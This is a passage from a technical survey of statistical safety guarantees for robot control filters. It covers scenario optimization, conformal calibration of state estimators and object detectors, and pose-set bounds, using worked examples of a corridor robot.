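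Scenario optimization finds the smallest set of a chosen family that contains all the samples, or all but k that the engineer discards. It then bounds the probability ε that a new sample falls outside. If the shape is fixed and only its size can vary, the condition for confidence 1 − β is

P(Binomial(N, ε) ≤ k) ≤ β.

Huang and colleagues use this same condition to choose their conformal threshold. With 100 samples and ε = β = 0.05, both methods discard the largest score and use the second largest. Dietrich and colleagues prove that the two methods give identical reachable sets when their parameters match.

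Dietrich and colleagues recommend scenario optimization partly on the grounds that conformal prediction needs more data for the same guarantee, but their experiment does not show this. They fitted an ellipse to the reachable states of a nonlinear oscillator and adjusted its size using 1,047 new samples, with α = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹. Conformal prediction reduced the ellipse's volume by 3.2, from about 19.5, while scenario optimization reduced it by 0.2. However, the two sets had different guarantees. For the conformal set, they used the ordinary threshold, which leaves 51 samples outside, and chose the sample size to keep coverage within five percentage points of 95%. At this confidence, the conformal set therefore guarantees only 90% coverage, while the scenario set guarantees 95% and leaves six samples outside. With 72,347 samples, the two sets were almost the same.

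Scenario optimization has an advantage when the engineer must also choose the set's shape, because the same samples can be used to fit the set and guarantee its coverage. For a box with free lower and upper limits on position and speed (four variables), 153 samples are enough at ε = β = 0.05. Conformal prediction needs only 59 calibration samples but requires separate data to choose the shape. However, it can calibrate any trained model, while the scenario bound used here applies only to convex problems and so does not cover neural network training.

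If the engineer already has a good set and only wants to know its failure rate, the holdout method gives the tightest bound. With 1,500 test samples for the oscillator, it bounded the probability of leaving the ellipse at 2.26%, compared with 2.80% for the repaired conformal bound.

### Probability coverage and distant states

All these guarantees limit how often the robot leaves a set, but not how far outside it may go. Suppose the corridor robot ends between 1.3 and 1.7 m from the wall in 97% of runs, but in the other 3% it slides on a wet patch and ends 0.4 m from the wall. The interval from 1.3 to 1.7 m is a valid 95% set and is well clear of the half-metre line, but it leaves out the reachable states at 0.4 m, which are past that line. More data can make the 97% estimate more precise without moving the interval closer to the wall.

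Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask when a probability guarantee also limits distance. They assume that the start region has no thin spikes, that every part of it has a minimum sampling density, and that the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L. Then every reachable state has at least probability

ρ (r / (2Re^(LT)))^n

within distance r of it. Here n is the number of state variables, T is the horizon, R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the start region, and ρ is the minimum density relative to uniform sampling. If the estimated set misses less probability than this, it cannot miss the whole neighbourhood, so it comes within r of every reachable state.

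If starting states are sampled uniformly from a disc of radius R = 1 m and LT = 1, a set that misses 5% of the probability is only guaranteed to lie within about 1.2 m of every reachable state. Reducing that distance to 10 cm requires a missed probability below 0.034%, or below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ with six state variables and the same R and LT. If a tiny change in the starting state decides whether the robot slides on the wet patch, the Lipschitz assumption fails and the distance guarantee no longer holds.

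Liu and colleagues also prove that no estimator based on independent random samples can avoid the exponential growth in the worst case. For the same 10 cm accuracy at 95% confidence, their lower bound is about 210 samples for two state variables and 7 million for six. Raising LT from 1 to 2 multiplies the six-variable bound by about 400. These results apply to reachable sets for a robot under a fixed controller, not to sets that cover every possible command.

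In simulations of a robot arm, the distance error fell as samples were added. The fitted trends imply that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples with four state variables and 65 times as many with eight. Searching for starting states that lead to extreme end states reduced these factors to about 7 and 23.

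## Filters that act on an estimated state

Most of the margins so far cover errors in predicted motion and assume that the filter receives the robot's true state x. In practice, a robot rarely measures its full state. An estimator computes an estimate x̂ from sensor readings, and the filter uses x̂ in place of x.

Suppose again that the corridor robot's estimate is 0.2 m too long, with γ = 1 per second. At a true distance of 0.6 m from the wall, the barrier condition permits an approach at 0.1 m/s, but the filter uses the estimate of 0.8 m and allows 0.3 m/s. If the robot can stop instantly, the filter can still prevent a violation once the estimate improves. A robot that drives at 2 m/s and brakes at no more than 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop. A filter that takes over at the last safe moment therefore does so at an estimated distance of 2.5 m, when the true distance is 2.3 m. Even if the estimate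 then improves, full braking stops the robot 0.3 m from the wall, inside the forbidden strip.

Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, give this as one of two reasons applying an ordinary filter to an estimate is unsound. The other is that the error changes as new measurements arrive, so a margin that covers it now may not cover it later.

### Safety for every state within the error bound

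If the estimation error ‖x − x̂‖ is at most q, the true state lies in a ball of radius q around the estimate. The basic repair is to accept a command only if it is safe at every state in that ball. For a barrier filter, let

c(x, u) = ⟨∇h(x), f(x, u)⟩ + γh(x),

where f is the true dynamics. The filter requires c(x̂ + ε, u) ≥ 0 for every ε of length at most q. The true state is one of the states checked, so the usual barrier argument applies to it as long as the bound holds. For the corridor robot, the worst case is an estimate that is too long by q. The condition becomes u ≤ γ(x̂ − q − 0.5), and the robot stops at an estimated distance of 0.5 + q.

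For most robots, the filter cannot check a whole ball of states in every control cycle. It can instead check the single condition c(x̂, u) ≥ Lq, where L is a Lipschitz constant of c with respect to the state.

In the corridor, L equals γ and the shortcut gives the smallest sufficient margin, but elsewhere the margin can be larger than necessary. For the robot with limited braking, h = x − 0.5 − v²/2 and the command is the deceleration b, so c = −v + vb + γh. With γ = 1 and speeds up to 2 m/s, the three terms have Lipschitz constants of 1, b and about 2.24. At full braking, b = 1 and the constants add up to 4.24, so the shortcut gives a margin of 0.42 for q = 0.1. But the first two terms cancel when b = 1, so the largest drop in c within the ball is about 0.23.

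### Calibration at each state of a grid

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, use this shortcut with a neural network that estimates the state from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They choose a grid of states such that every state in the workspace is within a distance η of a grid state. At each grid state x_j, a simulator generates many noisy readings, which give a conformal bound q_j on the network's error there. The bound for the whole workspace is

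q = max_j q_j + (L_p L_n + 1)η,

where L_p limits how fast the sensor reading changes with the state and L_n how fast the network's output changes with the reading. If the robot moves from a grid state to a point η away and the noise stays the same, the estimate changes by at most L_p L_n η and the true state by at most η.

The resulting bound holds with probability 1 − α at each fixed state, not only on average over states. However, the proof uses the same noise at two neighbouring states, so it needs the noise distribution to be the same at both, although the paper allows it to vary. The Lipschitz assumption is also hard to satisfy with LiDAR, because a beam that moves past a corner suddenly measures a much longer distance. Yang and colleagues estimated the constants from samples, which can only underestimate them.

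Their filter holds each command constant for a short interval. It uses a radius Δ slightly larger than q and takes a new reading after (Δ − q)/F seconds, where F is the robot's top speed. In that time the robot moves at most Δ − q, so it stays within Δ of the last estimate. A larger Δ allows longer intervals but makes the filter more conservative.

Yang and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated one-tenth-scale car in a hallway 1.5 m wide with a corner. The car measured distances with 64 laser beams, and exponential noise could only lengthen the measurements. They trained the network on 400,000 data points and calibrated it on 12,500. For α = 0.25 the bound was 0.34, and they set Δ to 0.35. With a constant decay rate, the car must stop approaching a wall when its estimated distance from it is 0.35 m, which leaves it the middle 0.8 m of the hallway. In 100 runs of 30 seconds, the car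 stayed safe 93% of the time with this margin and 16% without it.

The formal guarantee is far weaker than the car's observed performance. It gives a probability of 75% for one interval, which lasts about 7 ms at the car's top speed of √2 m/s. For m intervals it gives (1 − α)^m, which is effectively zero for the 4,243 intervals in a run. A 95% guarantee for the whole run would require α to be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and therefore at least 83,000 readings at every grid state. The car probably did better than the guarantee because a bad reading affects the command for only 7 ms, during which the car moves at most 1 cm, and the next reading has fresh noise. Fresh noise would not help if the estimator were always wrong at a particular corner.

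The method also depends on the robot having a top speed. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the robot's movement between readings has no guaranteed limit. Even a perfect estimate then leaves some risk of failure, in addition to the risk that the conformal bound fails. *Conformal Prediction in the Loop* (Zhang, Hoxha, Fainekos and Panagou, 2025) combines conformal bounds for learned estimators with risk-aware barrier functions for stochastic systems, whose motion is random.

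### A barrier–value function for the estimate

Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, obtain a guarantee for a whole run. They start from an existing combination of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and barrier functions. Let l(x) be the clearance from the unsafe region. The control barrier–value function is

B(x, t) = min over disturbances, max over commands of [min over s of e^(γ(s−t)) l(x(s))],

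where s runs from the current time t to the end of the task. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary safety value. With a positive γ, the exponential factor allows the clearance to shrink at rate γ, as a barrier function does. Because the computation accounts for the robot's command limits, a safe command exists at every state with B ≥ 0 where B is differentiable. The filter can also correct commands gradually instead of switching to a backup policy at the boundary.

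The existing function requires the robot's full state to be known. Jahanshahi and Chen compute it for the estimated state instead. Their score is the largest estimation error over the sampling times in a rollout, so with probability at least 1 − α, the error stays within q at every sampling time of a new rollout.

The error may grow between samples. They assume that it changes at a rate of at most L‖ε‖ + w, where ε = x − x̂ and w covers disturbances and noise. By Grönwall's inequality, which turns a limit on a growth rate into a limit on size, the error τ seconds after a sample is at most

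r(τ) = qe^(Lτ) + (w/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1).

Suppose the corridor robot's estimator continuously corrects its estimate by 2 m/s for each metre of difference between the measured and the estimated distance. If the measurement is accurate to 5 cm, the error changes at a rate of at most 2‖ε‖ + 0.1 m/s. With q = 0.15 m and samples every 0.05 s, the radius just before the next sample is

0.15 × 1.105 + 0.05 × 0.105 ≈ 0.171 m.

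At the next sample it returns to 0.15 m. With samples every half second, it would reach 0.49 m. An engineer who changes the sampling interval must recalibrate, because the score is then a maximum over different times.

This estimator reduces an error of 0.15 m because its correction of 0.3 m/s exceeds the 0.1 m/s that noise can add. The growth bound does not reflect this because it limits only the size of the change, not its direction.

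Next comes the tightened safety function, the smallest clearance at any state within r of the estimate:

l_r(x̂) = min over ‖ε‖ ≤ r of l(x̂ + ε).

In the corridor it is x̂ − 0.671, if we use the largest radius throughout. For a round obstacle, the tightening adds r to the obstacle's radius.

The filter also has to predict how the estimate will move. The estimate follows the commands, but it also shifts whenever a measurement corrects it. Jahanshahi and Chen treat these corrections as a disturbance of size at most

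G(L_y r + v̄),

where v̄ is the largest measurement noise, L_y limits how fast the noise-free measurement changes with the state, and G is the estimator's gain. For the corridor robot this is 2 × (0.171 + 0.05), or about 0.44 m/s.

With these bounds, they compute B in advance on a grid. During operation, a quadratic program considers the commands that satisfy the barrier condition for the worst permitted correction and picks the one closest to the proposed command. If the estimate starts where B ≥ 0 and the filter satisfies this condition throughout, the true state remains safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α. Outside the region where B ≥ 0, the program may have no solution.

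The worst-case corrections can make the filter very cautious. In the corridor with γ = 1, the condition is u ≤ x̂ − 0.671 − 0.442, so the robot stops at an estimated distance of 1.11 m. If the dynamics dx/dt = −u are exact, a filter that checks the error ball directly could let the robot approach to an estimated 0.67 m. The extra 0.44 m protects against a rapid fall in the estimate, even though the true distance cannot change while the robot stands still.

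A single radius q also has to be large enough for the times when the estimator is least accurate. Paudel and Borquez instead add the estimator's covariance to the variables of the reachability problem, so the margin grows and shrinks with the current uncertainty. This suits one of their simulated vehicles, which locates itself from a beacon whose noise increases with distance. They report that their filters nearly eliminated the collisions of a filter that treats the estimate as exact, and were less conservative than equally safe filters with padded margins. However, they assume Gaussian errors, and their guarantee applies to each instant separately, not to a whole run. The covariance also makes the computation harder. With four estimated variables, its ten entries bring the problem to 14 dimensions, compared with four in Jahanshahi and Chen's, so Paudel and Borquez approximate the value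 function with a neural network.

### The obstacle-avoidance case study

Jahanshahi and Chen simulated a vehicle that moves in a plane between round obstacles of radius 2. The controller sets the vehicle's acceleration, up to 4 along each axis, and receives only position measurements, with noise of up to 0.1 per axis. Random disturbances change the acceleration by up to 0.1 per axis. With 500 calibration rollouts and α = 0.05, the bound was the 476th smallest score, 0.0742. The filter updated every 0.02 s over a five-second run.

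The paper shows one run in which the vehicle passes safely between two obstacles. It also reports a safety rate above 95%, but gives neither the exact rate nor the number of runs, so the study is only weak evidence about how often the filter fails.

Some of the constants also look too small. The paper uses L = 0 and w = 0.0146 for error growth, but the estimator multiplies position noise by a gain of 2, so noise alone can change the position error at a rate of 0.2 per axis. The stated noise limit of 0.1315 is less than 0.141, the length of a noise vector with 0.1 on both axes. Deriving the constants from the stated equations and noise limits raises the largest error radius from about 0.0745 to 0.084 and the disturbance bound from 0.41 to 0.45. These increases are modest, but the theorem requires the constants to be true upper bounds.

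The calibration omits steady disturbances, which are a bigger concern. The estimator computes velocity from the commands and never corrects it with measurements. The random disturbances used in calibration mostly cancel out, but a steady push of 0.1 along one axis, which a slope or wind might cause, is also within the stated disturbance limit. After five seconds it would produce a velocity error of 0.5 and a position error of about 0.22, three times the calibrated bound. The value function protects against worst-case disturbances only while the estimation error stays within q, which was calibrated with random disturbances.

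### True states for calibration

Both methods need the true state to compute a calibration score. Yang and colleagues obtain it from a simulator, so their bound applies to a real car only if the simulator reproduces the real sensor's errors. Jahanshahi and Chen limit their method to settings where full-state data are available offline.

For a real robot, a motion-capture system in a laboratory could supply reference positions. If the reference is wrong by at most 2 cm, adding 2 cm to every score accounts for its error. It is harder to account for differences between the laboratory and the building where the robot will work. A camera-based estimator may perform well under laboratory lighting and badly in a dark corridor, where there is no reference system to measure its errors.

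*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) addresses this problem with an error margin that adapts to measurements unlike those in the training data, without requiring true states for them. This can make the filter more cautious in an unfamiliar corridor. But ordinary conformal calibration cannot guarantee the margin's coverage there, because it ranks errors that cannot be computed without true states.

### How much of the dynamics the filter must know

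Yang and colleagues assume that the true dynamics are known and use them to evaluate the barrier condition. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2020) makes a similar assumption for linear systems and uses learning only to extract state information from data such as camera images. If the dynamics are learned too, the filter needs a second margin for model error, and the two failure probabilities add. On the sloping floor, where the corridor robot drifts towards the wall at 0.1 m/s, a model-error bound of 0.1 m/s changes the condition to u ≤ γ(x̂ − q − 0.5) − 0.1.

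Jahanshahi and Chen also assume known dynamics, but their theorem depends on them less. The filter has to predict the estimate, and the engineer knows the estimator's equations because the estimator is software. The robot's true dynamics matter only through the estimation error and the limit on its growth.

On the sloping floor, the corridor robot's estimator does not model the drift, so its estimate settles 5 cm above the true distance. If the calibration rollouts are run on the same slope, q already includes this error. The engineer still has to raise w from 0.1 to 0.2 m/s, which increases the radius before the next sample from 17.1 to 17.6 cm. The method could therefore work with a learned model if the engineer has a valid limit on how fast the error can grow, but calibration data alone cannot provide that limit.

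### Calibration in the loop that the bound changes

Jahanshahi and Chen's guarantee requires the calibration rollouts and the new rollout to come from the same closed loop, so the policy-induced shift that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues analyse can invalidate it. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore calibrate with the filter running and repeat the calibration until q settles.

Their case study does not test whether this works. The vehicle and its estimator receive the same command, which affects both in the same way, so it cancels out of the error equation. The errors therefore have the same distribution under every controller, and repeated calibration changes q only through sampling variation.

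A camera-based estimator would be a harder test. Faster driving blurs the images and hard braking tilts the camera, so the errors depend on how the filter intervenes. A larger q could reduce the errors by making the robot brake earlier and more gently. It could also keep the robot so far from a wall that the camera can't resolve the details used for estimation. The error could then grow with the margin, and repeated calibration might never converge.

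## Bounding boxes from object detectors

An object detector is a neural network that locates objects in a camera image. For each object it finds, it outputs a bounding box (a rectangle aligned with the image edges), a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Unlike a state estimator, which always returns an estimate, a detector can miss an object completely.

Collision avoidance needs a box that contains the whole obstacle. A box that is too large leaves the robot less room to move, but if the box is too small, the filter treats part of the obstacle as free space. Detectors are usually judged by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which penalises both errors. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) reports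 that two detectors had average precision, a standard summary of detection accuracy, of 97% and 98% on aerial images of runways. When a detection also had to contain the whole runway, these figures fell to about 1%.

### A one-sided score

Let x̂ and ŷ denote the edges of the predicted box and x and y those of the true one, in pixels measured rightwards and downwards. The score is

s = max{x̂_min − x_min, ŷ_min − y_min, x_max − x̂_max, y_max − ŷ_max}.

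This is the largest amount by which the true box extends beyond the predicted one on any side. It is negative if the predicted box extends beyond the true one on all four sides.

Suppose the corridor robot's detector predicts a box from 100 to 140 px across and from 200 to 300 px down, while the true box runs from 97 to 145 and from 202 to 296. The true box extends past the left, top, right and bottom sides of the predicted box by 3, −2, 5 and −4 px, so the score, which is the largest of these, is 5 px. With 99 such scores and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest. If q is 6 px, the filter moves every side of a new box outwards by 6 px. The enlarged box then contains the true one with probability at least 0.9, provided the detector finds the obstacle.

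Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) proposed this score for railway signals in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*. Earlier, de Grancey, Adam and colleagues (2022) studied pedestrian detection with a separate margin for each side of the box in *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees*. With separate margins, the union bound requires a miscoverage level of α/4 per side. In the example, each margin is the second-largest error on its side, and the smallest usable calibration set grows from 9 boxes to 39.

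Separate margins can still be useful when a detector is less accurate on one side. For one of their detectors, Zouzou and colleagues obtained margins of 11.8 px on the left and 5.8 px at the top. With α = 0.3, their enlarged boxes contained the runway in 74–77% of cases, and the sides grew by 11–16% on average. Coverage probably exceeded the 70% target because the union bound is conservative. An engineer can avoid this by scaling the four errors before taking the maximum, as for the time steps of a plan. *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions* (Mukama, 2024) instead uses a copula, a function that describes how several quantities vary together.

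Margins can also be proportional to the size of the box. If the score divides horizontal errors by the predicted width and vertical errors by the predicted height, q = 0.05 adds 1 px to the left and right sides of a box 20 px wide and 20 px to those of a box 400 px wide. De Grancey and colleagues preferred fixed margins for pedestrians because nearby people have large boxes, which proportional margins would make too large to be useful.

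### Missed objects

To compute a score, the engineer must match predicted boxes to true ones. A common rule finds the best one-to-one pairing and rejects pairs whose IoU is below a threshold (0.3 in the railway study). An obstacle without an accepted match has no score and drops out of the calibration data.

The rule also removes the worst placement errors. If the predicted box covers only the left quarter of an obstacle 100 px wide, the IoU is 0.25, and the rule drops the pair along with its 75 px error. A stricter threshold therefore gives smaller margins, but for fewer obstacles. As Mukama notes, "the guarantees only apply to detected objects". If a detector finds 90% of obstacles and 95% of its enlarged boxes contain their obstacles, the method covers only 85.5% of all obstacles.

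The railway study shows how large the difference can be. Andéol and colleagues annotated 3,414 images from 41 videos filmed from the driver's position, and tested three detectors with α = 0.1. For detected signals, the table gives coverage and the average growth in box side length. The last column uses a different target, which is to leave at most 10% of an image's signals uncovered on average, counting those the detector missed.

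| Detector | One score for all sides | Separate margins | Growth when misses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 93%; 1.35× | 95%; 1.45× | Unattainable |
| DETR | 99%; 1.81× | 100%; 1.96× | Unattainable |
| DiffusionDet | 92%; 1.53× | 96%; 1.88× | 3.22× |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 94%; 1.33× | 95%; 1.34× | 13.06× |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 95%; 1.61× | 96%; 1.69× | 3.36× |

The fine-tuned YOLOv5m needs the smallest margin for detected signals but by far the largest when missed signals are included. Its boxes are few but accurate. A margin can cover a missed signal only by enlarging a box around something else, and such a box is useless for control. Two detectors left too many images without any box, so no margin could achieve the target coverage.

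Even the last column may understate the problem. Andéol and colleagues selected the images by running a detector with a low confidence threshold over the videos, which excluded scenes where it found nothing. They then labelled every visible signal in the selected images by hand. They do not report separating calibration and test images by railway line, so the results may not carry over to a new line.

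An engineer can keep misses in the calibration data by giving each one an infinite score. With 200 obstacles and α = 0.05, q is the 191st smallest score. If the detector missed six obstacles, q is the fourth-largest finite score. Dropping those six from the data would make q the ninth largest instead. With ten or more misses, q is infinite. A 95% guarantee for all obstacles therefore requires a detector that finds more than 95% of them.

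### Lowering the detection threshold

Detectors discard boxes whose confidence is below a threshold. Lowering it reduces misses but adds false alarms. Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, can choose the threshold with a guarantee. Let λ be a setting that makes the detector more cautious as it increases, and let L_i(λ) be a loss between 0 and 1 on image i that never rises with λ. The method takes the smallest λ for which

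(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next image. If the images are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next one is at most α. When the loss is 1 for a score above λ and 0 otherwise, the method gives the ordinary conformal bound q.

Suppose each of 200 images contains one obstacle, and the loss is 1 if the detector misses it. For α = 0.02, the total loss can be at most 3. If the detector misses eight obstacles at a threshold of 0.5 and three at 0.2, the engineer has to lower the threshold from 0.5 until the detector misses only three.

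In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) choose the threshold and then the box margin from the same images. They compute the threshold twice, with and without the added 1. Including the 1 is stricter and gives the lower threshold, which they use in deployment. They use the other threshold when calibrating the margin. The deployed detector therefore keeps every box kept during calibration, and perhaps more. An extra box can still increase the loss by replacing a better match, so they calibrate with an upper bound on the loss that never increases as boxes are added.

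The threshold step only checks that there are at least as many boxes as objects, wherever the boxes are. If an image contains four pedestrians, four boxes on an empty wall would satisfy it. The margin step catches this error because it compares every true object with its nearest predicted box and does not discard poor matches.

They tested the method on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. To keep enough boxes in 98% of images, the DETR detector had to output an average of 26 boxes per image, although a COCO image has about seven labelled objects. With looser targets of 97% for the number of boxes and 90% for containing the objects, DETR produced 24 boxes per image and YOLOv8 produced 15, but YOLOv8's boxes had to grow to 3.9 times their original side length, compared with 1.3 times for DETR. These figures come from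 the best of many configurations, and some others produced boxes as large as the image. *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection* (Andéol and Masséna, 2025) applies the method to railway signals.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms, and each one blocks space that is free. If one image in 50 has a false alarm in the robot's path and the camera takes ten images per second, the robot brakes unnecessarily every five seconds on average. Requiring a box to appear in two consecutive images would remove many false alarms, but it would also delay the reaction to real obstacles and could make the system miss more of them. The engineer therefore has to calibrate the detector and this rule together.

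*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes similar checks for implausible box positions and shapes and for objects that appear inconsistently over time. Some monitors discard uncertain detections. In a collision filter, discarding a box removes an obstacle, so an uncertain detection should instead make the robot slow down until other measurements confirm the obstacle or rule it out.

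No threshold provides a guarantee for objects that annotators did not label. If the calibration data contain labels only for pedestrians and carts, a detector that misses a ladder on the corridor floor incurs no loss.

### From a box to a region on the floor

A filter needs distances in metres, but a box gives only positions in the image. If the corridor robot's camera looks straight ahead from 0.5 m above a flat floor and has a focal length of 600 px, a point on the floor z metres ahead appears 600 × 0.5/z = 300/z px below the horizon. An obstacle whose box ends 100 px below the horizon therefore meets the floor 3 m ahead. Extending the box downward by a margin of 6 px reduces this distance to 2.83 m. The same margin has a much larger effect far away, reducing the distance from 15 m to 11.5 m for a box that ends 20 px below the horizon.

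The left and right edges of the box limit the obstacle's direction. A point u px to the right of the image centre lies u/600 m to the right for each metre ahead. If the enlarged box runs from 54 to 126 px right of the centre, the obstacle lies between two lines from the camera that run 0.09 and 0.21 m to the right per metre ahead. The image does not show how far back the obstacle extends, so the filter blocks everything between the lines from 2.83 m onwards. The distance from the robot to this region, minus the required clearance, can serve as h.

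This calculation can fail even when the enlarged box contains the true one. If braking tilts the camera down by 1°, the obstacle's base moves up in the image by more than 10 px, and the estimated distance is about 3.15 m even with the margin. The calculation can also fail for a low table, because the top can extend closer to the robot than the legs that determine the bottom edge of the box.

If the obstacle's height H is known, the distance is 600H/p, where p is the height of the box in pixels. Enlarging the box also shortens this estimate. But the assumed height must not exceed the true height. A 1.2 m tall child standing 3 m away has a box 240 px high, and a filter that assumes a height of 1.7 m would place the child at 4.25 m.

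A filter that chooses the height by class also needs protection against misclassification. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, first compute a set of labels that contains the true class with a chosen probability. They then adjust the box by a margin that allows for every class in the set. The failure probabilities of the label set and the margin add. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that larger label sets lead to wider boxes, because the margin has to suit the worst class in the set. For the same reason, the filter should use the smallest height that any class in the set allows.

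Calibrating in metres avoids accounting for each error separately. The score is the estimated distance minus the true distance to the nearest part of the obstacle, which a laser scanner can measure during calibration. If q is 0.3 m, the filter subtracts 0.3 m from each new estimate. This margin covers errors from camera tilt and overhanging parts only to the extent that they occur in the calibration drives, so policy-induced shift can invalidate it.

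### Covering every object in a scene

A 95% guarantee for each obstacle is weaker than a 95% guarantee for the whole scene. With five obstacles, the union bound gives a probability of at least 75% that all five boxes are large enough, and this rises only to 77% if the errors are independent. Objects in the same image also share lighting and blur, so their boxes are not independent examples.

Treating each image as one example solves both problems. The image's score is the largest score among its obstacles, or infinity if the detector missed any of them. The resulting q covers every obstacle in the next image with probability at least 1 − α. Even rare misses can use up most of α. If the detector misses each of five obstacles independently with probability 0.01, then about 4.9% of images contain a miss, which leaves about 0.1 percentage points of a 5% error allowance for placement errors.

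Other image-level guarantees are easier to satisfy but less useful for avoiding collisions. De Grancey and colleagues require the boxes to cover only 75% of the objects in an image. A limit of 5% on the average share of uncovered objects would let the detector miss one pedestrian in every group of 20. If the loss is the uncovered share of each object's area, a pedestrian's arm may remain outside the box.

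An engineer can make the strict target easier to meet by scoring only obstacles that the robot could reach before stopping. These obstacles are usually larger in the image and easier to detect. They must be selected by their true distances, because selecting them by the detector's output would again leave out the ones it missed. The guarantee still applies to one image from one viewpoint, not to a whole room.

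## From detected keypoints to a set of possible object poses

A robot that has a 3D model of an obstacle can estimate the obstacle's pose from a single image. The pose consists of a rotation R and a position t relative to the camera, six numbers in all. A bounding box does not show the rotation, and it gives the distance only with further assumptions, such as a flat floor.

A common method starts with keypoints, which are chosen points on the object's 3D model, such as the corners of a crate. For each keypoint, a neural network produces a heatmap, which gives every pixel a probability of showing that point. A solver then searches for the pose at which the 3D model's keypoints project as close as possible to the most likely pixels. This gives a single pose with no error bound.

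### Calibrating all keypoints together

Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, replace the single pose with a set that contains the true pose with probability at least 1 − α. Let ŷ_k be the most likely pixel for keypoint k, p_k the probability at that pixel, and y_k the true location. The score of an image is

s = max over k of p_k‖y_k − ŷ_k‖.

The score is large when the network assigns a high probability to a pixel far from the true one. If q is the conformal bound, a new image has s ≤ q exactly when each true keypoint k lies in the disc of radius q/p_k around ŷ_k. With q = 0.5, a peak probability of 0.05 gives a radius of 10 px, and 0.005 gives 100 px. A second version of the score uses the mean and covariance of the 100 most likely pixels instead of the single peak, which turns the discs into ellipses.

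As with the four sides of a bounding box, taking the maximum covers all the keypoints at once with probability at least 1 − α, without dividing α among them. But one badly placed keypoint raises the score of the whole image, and enough such images enlarge every disc. Yang and Pavone prove that applying any increasing function to the individual errors leaves the discs unchanged, because it preserves the order of the scores. This includes the slower-rising functions often used in robust statistics to dampen large errors.

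### The pose set and its coverage

Let Y_k be the position of keypoint k on the 3D model and π the camera's projection. The pose set is

S = {(R, t) : π(RY_k + t) lies in disc k for every k}.

The true keypoints are the projections of the model's keypoints at the true pose, so the true pose belongs to S exactly when all the true keypoints lie in their discs. S therefore contains the true pose with the same probability that the discs contain all the true keypoints.

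Checking whether a given pose belongs to S is easy, but describing the whole set is hard. Multiplying each disc condition by the squared depth of the keypoint turns it into a quadratic inequality in the entries of R and t. Together with the conditions that make R a rotation, these inequalities define a set that is generally not convex and may be empty.

To find a central pose, Yang and Pavone choose three keypoints at random, pick a random point in each of their discs and solve for the poses that match these points. They keep the poses that also satisfy the conditions for all the other keypoints. A thousand trials usually give about 100 valid poses, which they average in less than a second. The average may lie outside S, but this does not matter if the error bound covers the distance from the average to every pose in S.

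That bound is the largest distance from the central pose to any pose in S, calculated separately for rotation and position. An ordinary search could miss the worst pose and return too small a bound, so the method uses a semidefinite relaxation, which treats products of the unknowns as new variables and keeps only some of the relations between them. This gives a convex problem with more permitted solutions than the original, so its maximum can be too large but never too small. A second-order relaxation, which includes products of up to four unknowns, takes about 8 seconds. The first-order version takes about 0.1 seconds, but at α = 0.1 it never gave a rotation bound below 100°.

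Yang and Pavone tested the method on LineMOD Occlusion, which has 1,214 images of eight objects on a cluttered table. They calibrated on 200 of these images and tested on all 1,214, so about a sixth of the test images had also been used for calibration. For each object, the pose set contained the labelled pose in about 90% of images at α = 0.1 and about 60% at α = 0.4, generally within five percentage points of these figures. Whenever the set contained the labelled pose, the actual error was within the bound. They show the sizes of the bounds only in plots. Many are close to the actual errors, but some rotation bounds reach 180°, which allows any orientation.

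### What 10 pixels mean for a filter

Suppose the corridor robot's camera has a focal length of 600 px and sees a 0.2 m wide crate 2 m straight ahead, facing the camera. Each disc has a radius of 10 px, which at 2 m corresponds to 10 × 2/600 m, so the sideways uncertainty is about 3 cm.

The distance is much less certain because it depends on the crate's apparent width. Keypoints on the left and right edges appear 600 × 0.2/2 = 60 px apart. Each may be off by up to 10 px, so the true separation is between 40 and 80 px, and the crate is between 600 × 0.2/80 = 1.5 m and 600 × 0.2/40 = 3 m away. The crate could be even closer if its orientation is unknown, because a crate 1 m away and turned by 60° would also appear about 60 px wide. Keypoints at different heights help rule this out, because turning the crate about its vertical axis hardly changes its apparent height.

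The filter must use the smallest clearance over all poses in S, just as it does for the error ball around a state estimate. If the robot has to stay half a metre from the crate and γ = 1 per second, the permitted approach speed falls from 1.5 to 1 m/s. To drive behind the crate, the robot must allow for the crate being 3 m away. The range of possible distances narrows as the robot approaches. For a crate 1 m away, the same discs and accurate detections give a range of 0.86 to 1.2 m, and the robot stops only about 5 cm short of where it would with a perfect estimate.

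The filter also has to allow for error in the estimated rotation. If a 2 m plank may be turned up to 10° from its estimated direction, that error alone can put each end up to 17 cm from its estimated position. With a rotation bound of 180°, the filter must block a ball of 1 m radius around every possible position of the plank's centre.

### Faster and tighter enclosures

A ball containing all the possible positions of the crate's centre has a radius of 0.75 m. In the middle of a corridor 1.5 m wide, it would block the whole width, although the sideways error is only a few centimetres. For a crate that faces the camera, an ellipsoid contains the same positions in less than 1% of the ball's volume, because it extends 0.75 m from its centre in depth but less than 4 cm in the other directions.

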